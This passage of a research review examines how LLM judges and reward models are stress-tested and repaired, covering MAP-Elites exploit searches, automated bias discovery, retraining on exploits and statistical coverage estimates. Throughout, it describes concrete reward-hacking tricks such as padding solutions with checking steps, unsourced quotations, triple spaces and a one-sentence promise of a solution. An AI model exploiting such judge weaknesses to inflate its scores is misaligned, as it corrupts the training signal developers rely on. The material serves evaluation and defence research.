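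The table shows how often each change raised a judge's score by more than 10 percent of its original value.

| Judge | Added steps | Reordered steps | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-8B | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

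These rates aren't comparable with the 16.8 percent from the MAP-Elites search. The edits in EST-PRM don't make a right answer wrong, and when the original score is low, a small rise is enough to meet the threshold of a 10 percent relative increase, for example from 0.050 to 0.056.

The fixed tests had already exposed the Qwen judge's weakness to added steps, and Shihab and colleagues had derived the same padding formula. Shihab and Afrin started their search from these transformations. The search showed that padding, already a known attack, can lift a wrong solution above a correct one, and it measured by how much. The fixed tests also found that reordering was the main weakness of two judges, which the MAP-Elites grid could not test. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the judge's scores might find failures that their fixed changes miss.

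### MAP-Elites against simpler searches

Shihab and Afrin compared MAP-Elites with three other methods on the Qwen judge with mean pooling, giving each method 45 judge calls per problem. They report two comparisons, the second on 54 of the problems. The last column gives the average of each problem's best gain.

| Method | Exploit coverage, first comparison | Exploit coverage, second comparison | Average best gain, second comparison |
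|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every cell | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.024 |
| Random edits | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| MAP-Elites | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.021 |
| Single-objective search | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.009 |

MAP-Elites covered two to three times as many cells as single-objective search. But random edits did at least as well as MAP-Elites, and trying every cell did better in both comparisons. The differences among the top methods are small. Coverage of 0.48 means 12 cells and 0.40 means 10, and an exploit on a single problem can add a cell. The results give no sign that MAP-Elites is better than random edits, though they don't establish that it is worse.

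The win over single-objective search is less impressive because that search also did badly at its own task, finding the largest gain. Its average best gain was less than half that of random edits. A likely reason is that most edits gained nothing. Until the search finds an exploit, the scores can't guide it, and it may keep trying edits close to its starting point. A version that restarted from different families might have done much better.

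The grid's small size explains most of the ranking. It has only 25 cells, so enumeration can test all of them with 25 of its 45 calls. If random edits are equally likely to land in any cell, 45 of them will reach about 21 cells on average. MAP-Elites reached only about 18 per problem in the smaller run, because it makes small changes to stored edits and often returns to cells it has already tested.

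The archive was also of little use as a source of stepping stones, because a parent couldn't pass on the words that had fooled the judge.

Shihab and Afrin accept that the experiment doesn't demonstrate a need for quality-diversity search, and say the archive's value is that it organizes failures by type. But that organization comes from the grid, and a tester can sort the results of any method into the same cells. On this problem, enumeration would produce the same kind of map with slightly more cells filled.

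### What a fairer test would need

A fairer test would have far more possible edits than judge calls. In Mouret and Clune's experiment with neural networks, MAP-Elites beat random sampling and single-objective search on a map of 512 by 512 cells. Each method had 10,000 evaluations, so none could reach more than 4 percent of the cells. Mouret and Clune also couldn't tell which cell a network belonged to until they had built and measured it.

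A search on judges could reach a similar scale by applying edits on top of earlier edits. With 25 possible edits at each stage, there are 15,625 sequences of three, and 45 calls would cover 0.3 percent of them. Letting a language model rewrite the parent's text freely would enlarge the space further, but the tester would have to label each result to learn which cell it belongs in. Shihab and Afrin planned to include a language model that wrote its own edits, but did not run that part.

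A larger space isn't enough if the judge has one easy weakness. Under mean pooling, adding high-scoring steps steadily raises the score, so almost any method that tries padding will succeed. A judge that scores a solution by the product or minimum of its step scores would be a better target, because an exploit there may need several changes that each have little effect alone. The answer check would also have to count empty and incomplete answers as wrong, or the search would again miss the failure that Tiwari and colleagues found.

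The rival methods should include random rewriting and a single-objective search with restarts, as well as direct requests for each cell. They could also reuse results from earlier problems. Shihab and Afrin's search started from scratch on each problem, even though padding kept working, so a method that tried earlier successes first might have needed far fewer than 45 calls.

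## Searching for a judge's biases in plain language

In Shihab and Afrin's experiment, padding kept working across problems, so many of their exploits were probably examples of a single bias. A search can look for the bias itself if its candidates are descriptions of features, such as "adds redundant checking steps", instead of altered solutions. Wang and colleagues built such a search for reward models. Testing a description takes more judge calls than testing one text, because bias strength is an average over many matched pairs. But each result covers many responses, and a developer can read it.

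### How the search works

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as debugging Python code or opinions about politicians, and had language models expand each topic into a set of user prompts. Each topic gets its own search, which has five steps:

1. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and proposes features that might explain the scores. It sees the scores reversed, so the answers with the highest rewards look like the worst ones. This encourages it to name undesirable features.
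3. A language model groups about 250 proposals by meaning. The search keeps one from each group, 64 in all.
4. The search measures each feature's bias strength and its win rate with the reference judge, using 16 prompts in the first round and 32 in later ones. It keeps the 16 most promising features.
5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor. These join their parents, the search merges near-duplicates, and the next round starts at step 4.

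The prompt in step 2 never mentions reward models, because the language model might then list biases it had read about.

Step 4 selects features for high bias strength and low win rate. The search first removes some of the features that do worst on each measure. It then takes the features on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other feature beats on both measures. If this gives fewer than 16 features, it adds the frontier of the remaining ones and repeats until it has 16.

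After the fifth round, ten features go on to a validation test with new prompts. The search uses only GPT-5-mini to write the matched pairs, but validation adds rewriting models from Anthropic and xAI. Usually zero to five features pass for each topic.

Like MAP-Elites, this search keeps many candidates, varies them, and makes parents compete with their offspring, but it has no grid to reserve a place for an unusual feature. It maintains diversity by merging similar descriptions and by using two goals, which leaves room for features that do well on only one. Variations of one strong feature could still take most of the 16 places if they differed enough to avoid merging.

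The topics are partly like the cells of a grid. Each has separate results, so finding biases in 7 of the 20 topics is comparable to an exploit coverage of 35 percent. However, the search never carries features from one topic to another, whereas in MAP-Elites a variation of one cell's elite can land in any other cell.

### Results on a leading reward model

The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a standard benchmark for reward models at the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases. Wang and colleagues retested them on unseen prompts and required each effect to hold with at least two of the three rewriting models. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the reference judge. The table gives some examples, with the range across the rewriting models.

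| Topic | Feature | Rise in reward | Win rate with the reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official or agency without a source | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Opinions on politics | Puts triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 |
| The model's consciousness | Claims to learn continuously from conversations | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests professional help if the topic is distressing | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
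| Unethical requests | Lists mistakes that lead to getting caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| Ideas for TikTok videos | Uses long paragraphs instead of short lines | 0.27 to 6.37 | 0.18 to 0.33 |

The last feature failed the final test for the reward model. Its reward rose by 6.37 with GPT-5-mini's rewrites but by less than 1 with those of the other two models, so GPT-5-mini was probably changing something else as well. GPT-5-mini produced the largest rise for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. It may make larger edits, but the search may also have favoured features that GPT-5-mini rewrites in a way the reward model scores highly.

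The evidence is weaker for two of the ten confirmed biases. For the advice about getting caught, the reward rose clearly with the rewrites from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the reference judge rated the feature negatively in those from OpenAI and xAI. Each effect holds with two rewriting models, but only the rewrites from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini show both. The same is true of encouraging conspiracy theorists to gather evidence. For each of the other eight biases, the rewrites from at least two models show both effects.

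A description can also be narrower than the bias behind it. After the search found the unsourced quotations, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader feature by hand, covering any specific, subtly false details about the made-up event. This raised the reward by 2.52 ± 0.51, about twice as much as the quotations did. The reference judge preferred the version with false details only 15.6 percent of the time. A developer who trained the reward model to ignore unsourced quotations might not fix its broader bias toward false details.

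### From spelling errors to triple spaces

The triple-space bias is the strangest on the list, and the search reached it through features that were not biases at all:

| Round | Feature | Bias strength | Win rate with the reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces in place of one | 0.41 | 0.03 |

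The reward model correctly penalized the first two features, so a search for the highest bias strength would probably have dropped them. They were useful because they led to spacing, which makes them stepping stones like those in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments. The search didn't need an archive to preserve them, probably because the reference judge's strong preference against them kept them near the frontier.

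The discovery also took luck, since this whole line of features began with a typo in one sampled response.

Wang and colleagues then measured how triple spaces changed the reward on all 20 topics. It clearly rose on 11 and fell on seven. The largest rise was 2.37, for conspiracy theories, and the largest fall was 3.68, for workplace emails. The average change across all topics was only about 0.07, so a search on a general mix of prompts could easily have missed this bias.

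Triple spaces also raised the reward in five topics where the search had found nothing, such as medical advice and moral dilemmas. The reference judge would almost certainly penalize triple spaces there too, so trying this one feature in every topic would have raised the number of topics with a known bias from 7 to 12. Passing candidates between cells, as MAP-Elites does, would have helped a lot here.

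### Whether more rounds help

To test whether repeated rounds are worthwhile, Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each proposed 320 features per topic. The first had five rounds with four variations of each survivor, and the second had three rounds with eight. The third had a single round, in which a language model wrote four variations of each of the 64 starting features before any had been tested, so unlike the other two, it could not concentrate on features that had done well.

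The number of measurements was also similar. If each feature tested on one prompt counts as one measurement, the five-round search needed at most about 11,300 per topic and the other two about 10,200.

The comparison used a new measure, the diversity-adjusted bias strength. It first drops features whose win rate with the reference judge exceeds a chosen threshold, then sorts the rest from strongest to weakest and computes

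$$\text{DABS}=\sum_i R(A_i)\,\Big(1-\max_{j<i}\,\langle e_i,e_j\rangle\Big)$$

Here $R(A_i)$ is the bias strength of feature $i$, and $e_i$ is an embedding of its description, scaled to length 1. The product $\langle e_i,e_j\rangle$ is close to 1 when two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. The more a feature resembles a stronger one, the less it therefore counts, and the strongest feature counts in full.

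Suppose a search finds three biases with strengths of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 (invented numbers). If the second has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, it adds only 0.15 to the total. If the third's highest similarity to either of the others is 0.2, it adds 0.8. The total is 2.95, compared with 4.5 without the adjustment for similarity.

This works like a QD-score without a grid, so nobody has to define cells. But it measures differences between descriptions, and two differently worded descriptions can refer to the same bias. "Sounds like an expert" and "uses technical terms" might count as two biases even though the same words in a response trigger both.

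By this measure, five rounds did best, followed by three and then one. The trends were roughly consistent across the six topics where any search found a bias. Wang and colleagues ran each search only once because of the cost, and they caution that firm conclusions would need more runs. None of these searches found a bias on political opinions, although the main search had found the triple-space bias there with the same settings as the five-round search, so a repeat of the same search can evidently miss a bias that an earlier run found.

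### A test with planted biases

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues planted biases to see whether the language model in step 2 would notice them. They used two copies of the same reward model, one in each role. When a response had a chosen feature, they added a bonus to one copy's score and subtracted the same amount from the other's, then added random noise to both. The features were an opening such as "Sure", section headers and lists.

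The model often proposed the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The feature's frequency in the sampled responses mattered more, and detection worked best when many responses had the feature and many did not. Each setting had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The first step can therefore suggest only features that appear in some samples, so later rounds have to find the rest. Five of the 17 candidates, including triple spaces, appeared in essentially none of the sampled responses. This supports using variation, although the single-round search could also have proposed features that no sample contained.

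Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and widespread bias. The test doesn't fully support this, because it covered only three simple formatting features and the first step of the search.

### Biases from a judge's own explanations

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses LLM judges' explanations of their verdicts to find their biases. It starts with a library of seven known biases. A second language model, the teacher, takes pairs of answers and rewrites the worse answer in each to show a random bias from the library. The judge compares the pair and explains its choice. When it chooses wrongly, it must explain its reasoning further, which tends to expose more errors. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases behind them and merges similar ones.

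The search then tests each new bias on JudgeBench, a set of 620 answer pairs with objectively correct labels. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers to show the bias, and the search adds the bias to the library if the judge's error rate goes up. The search stops when no new bias passes, when the library stops changing, or after four rounds.

The method confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Among three Qwen2.5 models, larger judges had fewer confirmed biases.

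The counts are less reliable than they look, because the method confirms a bias if the error rate increases at all. A feature with no effect could pass about half the time by chance. Wang and colleagues' validation is much stricter. The counts also depend on the teacher and the amount of data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the method confirmed 29 biases with one teacher, 19 with another and 9 with a third. In a separate test limited to one round, using four times as much data raised the count for this judge from 11 to 21. The judge may therefore have other biases even after the library stops growing with a given teacher and dataset.

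Length may explain much of the effect. On another benchmark, rewriting raised the Llama judge's error rate from 24.9 to 46.4 percent, but cutting the rewritten answers to their original length lowered it to 27.9 percent. Lai and colleagues take the remaining increase as evidence that length isn't the only cause. Cutting the answers may also have removed some of the biased text, so the test can't cleanly separate the effect of length from that of the biased text.

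Lai and colleagues also trained two judges on preference data that included the rewritten answers, which lowered one judge's error rate from 14.3 to 13.3 percent and the other's from 21.5 to 20.3 percent. These gains over the untrained judges were small, but training on the original preference data made both judges worse, so the rewritten answers helped.

### Training a model to explain scores

Both of these searches start over for every judge. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to explain a particular reward model's scores, so that it can explain new pairs of responses without further tests. The explainer names features that might account for the difference in score between two responses. During training, a rewriting model adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the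 higher score falls, training makes the explainer more likely to produce explanations of that kind.

On one reward model, 48 percent of the trained explainer's features passed both tests, compared with 36 percent for GPT-4o. More than half still failed at least one test, so a developer would have to test each one before relying on it.

He and colleagues applied the method to 50 response pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B and arrived at six possible biases:

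- padding
- polished, technical language
- restating the user's own details
- adding related topics that nobody asked about
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

The rewriting tests show that a feature affects the reward model's score, but not whether it improves the response. A language model judged that when it filtered the list. Stating uncertainty precisely, for instance, can be useful to a reader if the figures are right. Wang and colleagues' win rate is a stronger check because it compares actual responses.

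The list did help repair reward models. He and colleagues inserted the six features into rejected responses and retrained three reward models on the edited data. They trained other copies on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The scores below are from a benchmark of tricks that fool reward models.

| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
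| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The targeted data did best every time, but ordinary data produced most of the gain for all three models. Without the comparison to ordinary data, the list of biases would have seemed much more useful than it was.

Once a bias has been named, developers can also correct it without retraining the whole model. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the last layer of a reward model, which turns its internal representation into a score. It learns how to reduce the effect of features such as length and confidence, then picks the edits that matter for a given dataset. On average across five reward models, it improved results on three benchmarks by 6.9 to 18.0 percentage points. However, *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) found that judges have different weaknesses and that attacks don't transfer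 easily between them, so developers can't assume that one list of biases will cover every judge.

### Known biases that the search did not list

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for specific biases, and one of the five was the Skywork model that Wang and colleagues had searched. The results therefore give some idea of what the search missed. All five models had problems of every kind tested:

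- **Length.** An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones had overcorrected, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.
- **Overconfidence.** The models preferred wrong answers stated directly to the same answers stated with doubt. When the correct answer expressed doubt, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent.
- **Agreement with the user.** When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user on 24 to 63 percent of questions that they could otherwise get right. The figure for the Skywork model was 31 percent.
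- **Position.** The order of the answer options changed the results by 2 to 28 percent.
- **Model style.** Rewards rose or fell with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models.

Wang and colleagues' list contains no general bias towards agreement, although one of their topics was users who strongly believe a misconception. The closest entry is praising a conspiracy theorist's vigilance. Biases involving length and confidence were hard to find because the rewriting model had instructions to keep each response's length, style and tone about the same, which stopped those qualities from confounding the comparisons between matched pairs. The instructions also discouraged features that require major changes to a response, so the search would probably have missed the failure that Tiwari and colleagues found, where a judge gave a perfect score to a single sentence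 that promised a solution.

Model style is difficult for another reason. The description "resembles the writing of this model" is short, but it doesn't specify which words a rewriting model should change. The resemblance may consist of hundreds of small choices, none of which affects the score much by itself. Fein and colleagues measured how likely each response was under one language model, compared with a panel of others, and checked whether this correlated with the reward. The correlation averaged only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

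Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases. They took the average difference between a reward model's internal representations of responses with and without a feature, then removed that direction from the representations. This reduced the biases related to length, doubt and position, and average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by less than one percentage point. The method did not work for agreement, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones.

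### Descriptions or individual exploits

A list of biases is easier to use than an archive of exploits when many failures share a describable cause. A developer would have learned more from the statement "added steps raise the average" than from the ten filled cells in Shihab and Afrin's map. The developer could also use that statement to predict what will happen on new problems, then test the prediction with new pairs.

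Some failures can't be described in plain language. The 100 optimized tokens that Tiwari and colleagues appended to solutions had a large effect on one judge, but nobody could write a similar string from a description of it. A search over descriptions also misses errors that depend on the details of one problem. It misses pairs of features that fool the judge only in combination, too, unless someone proposes the combination. An archive can store examples of all these failures without needing a description of them.

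The two kinds of search could support each other. The planted-bias test showed that a language model can suggest only what it sees in the samples, and ordinary samples contain few strange responses. An archive of exploits, shown with the original texts, would give the model stranger examples. Testing its suggestions on matched pairs could then show which ones hold for many responses. Exploits that no description explained would stay in the archive as individual cases.

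## What a covered map guarantees and whether it helps repair the judge

A developer with an archive of exploits will usually want to retrain the judge on them and then find out how bad the remaining exploits could be. How much a map with most cells repaired guarantees depends on what counts as repaired, and on whether the developer cares about the average exploit or the worst one.

### Cells visited, exploited and repaired

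Shihab and Afrin define robustness coverage as the share of cells that have, after repair, a proven upper limit on the gain from any exploit in the cell. It supplements visit coverage and exploit coverage, which record where a search has looked and where it has found exploits.

Such an upper limit is much harder to establish than the other two measures. If a search finds a gain of 0.1 in a cell, the worst exploit there has a gain of at least 0.1. An upper limit has to hold for every text that belongs in the cell, including texts nobody has written. Retraining the judge on the cell's elite doesn't establish one, because another wording may still work. In practice, Shihab and Afrin propose treating a cell as repaired if a new search from scratch finds no gain above a chosen level within a fixed budget. They note that this only approximates the proof their theorem requires.

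### What a repaired fraction guarantees

Suppose that a developer did have proven limits for a fraction $\rho$ of the cells. Call the worst gain in a cell its severity, and let $\varepsilon$ be the highest severity that can remain in a repaired cell. Let $U$ be the highest severity among the other cells before the repair, and let $\zeta$ be the most that retraining made any of them worse, which Shihab and Afrin call spillover. Then

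$$\text{average severity}\le \rho\,\varepsilon+(1-\rho)(U+\zeta),\qquad \text{worst severity}\le\max\{\varepsilon,\ U+\zeta\}$$

and at most a fraction $1-\rho$ of the cells can have a severity above $\varepsilon$.

Suppose a grid has 25 cells, with 20 repaired to a severity of 0.02 and the other five at no more than 0.294, the largest gain the search found on the Qwen judge. Without spillover, the average severity is at most $0.8\times0.02+0.2\times0.294\approx0.075$, and no more than five cells exceed 0.02, but the worst cell could still be at 0.294. If spillover from retraining could have made the five unrepaired cells worse by 0.1, the limits on the average and the worst cell rise to about 0.095 and 0.394.

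The average weights all cells equally, and Shihab and Afrin recommend changing the weights if some kinds of input are more common than others. If half of all attacks fell into the five unrepaired cells, the limit on the average would be 0.157. A policy trained against the judge can raise the average further, because it learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. Once it finds the worst cell, the average over its outputs approaches the worst case, and the repairs to other cells no longer reduce it.

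The worst severity doesn't necessarily shrink as coverage grows. Suppose all 25 cells have a severity of 0.294 and a perfect repair brings 24 of them down to zero. Coverage is 96 percent, but the last cell still has a severity of 0.294. Repairing the cells in a different order wouldn't help, because they are all equally bad. Any guarantee about the worst case therefore needs more information than the number of repaired cells.

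### A map with known severities

Real maps are less uniform than this, so Shihab and Afrin also simulated a map with a known severity for every cell. It had 576 cells, with a few peaks of high severity and many nearly harmless cells, and they scaled the highest severity to 1. MAP-Elites explored the map by moving one cell at a time, and a simulated repair then set the severity of every visited cell to 0.017. The last column below shows what the worst severity would be if it fell in proportion to coverage.

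| Evaluations | Cells covered | Worst remaining severity | If proportional to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 | 0.727 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 | 0.467 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 | 0.197 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 | 0.057 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 | 0.019 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Raising coverage from 55 to 82 percent did not improve the worst case. At 96 percent, the worst remaining cell was about eleven times as severe as proportional improvement would predict. At 99.8 percent, only one cell remained, and its severity was still 0.149.

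Repair always works in this simulation, so the table is a check on the arithmetic of the guarantee, not evidence about retraining a real judge. As in the real searches, MAP-Elites covered the map more slowly than trying each cell once would have. Trying each cell once would have taken 576 evaluations, and MAP-Elites had covered only 82 percent of the map after 1,000.

### A limit on the worst case

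A guarantee about the worst case has to rule out a severe exploit hiding between the tested ones. Another theorem by Shihab and Afrin does this with two further quantities. The covering radius $r$ is the largest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one. The constant $L$ limits how quickly the gain can change with distance: if two attacks are a distance $d$ apart, their gains differ by at most $L\,d$. If every tested attack has a gain of at most $\varepsilon$ after the repair, then

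$$\text{worst gain}\le\varepsilon+L\,r$$

Any attack lies within $r$ of some tested attack. The tested attack gains at most $\varepsilon$, and the gain can rise by at most $L\,r$ over that distance, so no attack can gain more than $\varepsilon + L\,r$. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, $L=0.5$ and $r=0.1$, this limit is 0.07. If the measurements are noisy, the limit must also include the largest possible measurement error.

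Shihab and Afrin illustrated the formula with numbers from the Qwen judge. They defined the distance between two edits as 1 if the edits came from different families, plus a quarter for each level of difference in magnitude. The largest change in gain they observed per unit of distance was 0.46. With 5, 10, 15 or 20 of the 25 cells tested, the radius was 1 and the limit was 0.48, which is useless because it is higher than any gain the search found. With all 25 cells tested, the radius fell to zero and the limit to 0.02.

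Shihab and Afrin stress that even the 0.02 is not a real guarantee. It assumes that the repair had brought every tested cell down to 0.02. The 0.46 is also only the steepest change among the edits they tried, and a steeper one may exist. There is little reason to expect a small limit on this steepness in language, since adding the word "not" barely changes a text by most measures of distance but can reverse its meaning.

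The radius is no easier to obtain, because it depends on the distance to every possible attack, including kinds nobody has thought of, such as the one-sentence promise of a solution that earned a perfect score from this judge under minimum pooling. A radius of zero on the grid means only that the search tested every cell. The distance between two texts in the same cell is zero, but their gains can differ, so no value of $L$ makes the formula valid for individual texts.

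### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Statistics offers a weaker but more practical assurance. Instead of limiting the worst case, it estimates how likely the next test is to reveal a type of failure that no earlier test has shown. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the standard method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and ecologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the sample size:

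$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

A type seen only once was nearly missed, so a sample with many such types has probably missed others.

Suppose a tester randomly samples answers from a fixed model and keeps those that the reference check confirms as exploits of the judge. Among 40 exploits, 22 add checking steps, nine repeat the answer, four appeal to authority, two cite an invented source, and three are each the only example of their type. The estimated chance that the next exploit is a new type is $3/40$, or 7.5 percent. If it took 1,000 sampled answers to find the 40 exploits, the estimated chance that the next answer reveals a new type is $3/1000$, or 0.3 percent.

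A related formula, the Chao1 estimator, estimates the total number of types by adding $\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$ to the number already seen, where $f_2$ is the number of types seen exactly twice. In the example, this adds about 4.4 to the seven known types. The estimate is fragile. If one of the three types seen only once had turned up a second time, the estimated total would drop from about eleven to eight.

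Good–Turing estimates can also be unreliable in small samples. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which occur once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 0.20. This is close to the true value, which is 0.21 under the paper's assumptions about the unseen answers. But the estimate would have been 0.27 if one more meaning had occurred once, and 0.13 if one fewer had.

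*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a general guarantee for independent samples. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no larger than

$$\frac1n+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

At 95 percent confidence, the error bound is 0.83 for 40 samples, 0.16 for 1,000 and 0.05 for 10,000. Actual errors are often much smaller, but a tester with only a few dozen exploits can't count on that.

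The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing to the conditions that machine-learning systems encounter in use, calls this definition a key step. If every wording counts as its own type, nearly every exploit is unique and the estimate is close to 100 percent, but if all exploits count as one type, the estimate is zero. The tester therefore can't rely on statistics to choose the map dimensions.

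*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this approach to fuzzing, a software-testing method that runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing library, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths through the code exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was less than 1 in a million. Not every new path contains a bug, so these figures are meant as upper limits on the chance of finding a bug.

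The estimates of the total number of paths were rougher. The counts reported after 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370, and those after 24 hours imply about 5,200. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392. The 12-hour estimate was too high, and the 24-hour estimate was too low even though it was based on 125 million inputs.

Böhme points out that such claims apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. The same limit applies when testing judges. A sampler that only adds text to complete solutions could bring its estimate close to zero without ever trying an empty answer.

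### Why an adaptive search breaks the estimate

Good–Turing assumes that every sample comes from the same source and that earlier samples don't affect later ones. Many fuzzers violate this, because they save any input that reaches new code and generate further inputs from it. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues explain in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* that each saved input changes the probabilities of all later inputs. MAP-Elites works in the same way, since each new elite becomes a possible parent.

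Adaptive search can make the estimate too low. When the search finds a rare exploit, it starts producing variations of it, so a type seen once is soon seen ten times. The number of types seen only once therefore falls, even if many types remain undiscovered. Varying the new exploit may also lead to further types, so the chance of a discovery can rise while the estimate falls.

Böhme's first experiments suggested that the problem was manageable, since the estimates still performed reasonably well on an adaptive fuzzer. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk in adaptive testing. A tester who relied on them might stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

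Several corrections exist, but none is accurate enough to rely on. Liyanage and colleagues shuffle short stretches of a campaign, during which the probabilities change little, so that each stretch resembles independent sampling. Their predictions of how fast new code would be reached had errors at least ten times smaller than the standard method's on four of five programs, but they used week-long campaigns. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested three estimators on adaptive fuzzing of eight programs. One was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and the other two were too high, typically by a factor of 10 to 100.

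Lee and Böhme also fixed a separate problem that matters for judges, which is that one input can reveal many new things at once. In their illustration, a single run of a program reaches about 1,000 new parts of the code, and the Good–Turing estimate jumps to 10, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Their method counts the runs that reach a part seen only once, rather than the parts themselves, and the estimate stays at 0.03. Without adaptive sampling, this reduced the median error to about a fifth. A wrong answer that fools a judge with five new tricks should likewise count as one discovery.

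The same way of counting can work for adaptive searches of judges if the tester treats an entire run as one sample. Runs with different random seeds are independent, even though the candidates within each run are not. If a tester runs ten searches and two of them each find a type of exploit that no other run found, the chance that an eleventh run finds something new is roughly 20 percent. This estimate is imprecise because ten runs are a small sample, and it applies only to further runs of the same search. The tester could also keep a separate random sample for the estimate and use the adaptive search only to find exploits.

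The estimate describes only the source that produced the samples. Training a policy against the judge changes that source, so exploits that were extremely rare can become common.

### Retraining a judge on its own exploits

Shihab and Afrin then tried to repair the mean-pooling Qwen judge. They first trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original model unchanged, simply to lower the scores of the archived exploits. A new search then found one exploit, with a gain of 0.0012, compared with 44 in the original search. On MATH-500 the count fell from 41 to zero. These before-and-after comparisons did not match the searches problem by problem, so Shihab and Afrin then ran a stricter experiment.

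They split the GSM8K problems into 53 for repair and 54 for evaluation. The search found 20 exploits on the repair problems. Training penalized the judge whenever it failed to score an exploit at least 0.10 below the original correct solution, and a second term kept its scores on ordinary solutions close to their earlier values. They repeated the training with three random seeds, then attacked each repaired judge from scratch using two random seeds.

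The share of evaluation problems with an exploit fell from 0.148 (eight problems) to between 0.037 and 0.074 (two to four problems). The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so the worst exploit was still more than half as strong as before. The guarantees allow this combination of a large improvement in the average and a smaller one in the worst case.

To test whether the archive was responsible, Shihab and Afrin repeated the repair with exploits from random edits, from trying every cell, and from selecting only the strongest attacks. In another control, they trained only on ordinary solutions. AUROC in the table is the probability that the judge ranks a random correct solution above a random corrupted one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the truth (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

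| Exploits used for repair | Problems still exploited | Fall in average best gain | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 8 of 54 | | 0.884 | 0.342 |
| MAP-Elites archive | 2 to 4 | 0.012 to 0.015 | 0.915 to 0.935 | 0.365 to 0.385 |
| Random edits | 2 | 0.016 to 0.017 | 0.937 to 0.938 | 0.390 to 0.392 |
| Every cell | 2 | 0.016 to 0.017 | 0.938 to 0.939 | 0.391 to 0.392 |
| Strongest only | 2 | 0.016 | 0.941 to 0.949 | 0.393 to 0.402 |
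| Ordinary solutions only | 8 | 0 | 0.884 | 0.342 |

The other exploit sets worked at least as well as the archive, although they contained 13 exploits each and the archive supplied 20. A difference of one or two problems out of 54 is too small to show that the archive is worse. But the improvement didn't require the archive, and Shihab and Afrin credit it to training on exploits of any origin.

All 20 exploits from the archive belonged to the family that adds checking steps, so the archive provided no variety. A judge with several unrelated weaknesses would be a better test, and one worth running because Bukharin and colleagues suspected that a lack of diversity limited their own repair. Shihab and Afrin had planned to repair some families of edits and attack with another, but every exploit in the repair group came from the family reserved for the attack. They also attacked the repaired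 judges with new wordings of the same edits, but these had fooled the original judge on only about two problems, too few to show whether the repair extends to new wordings.

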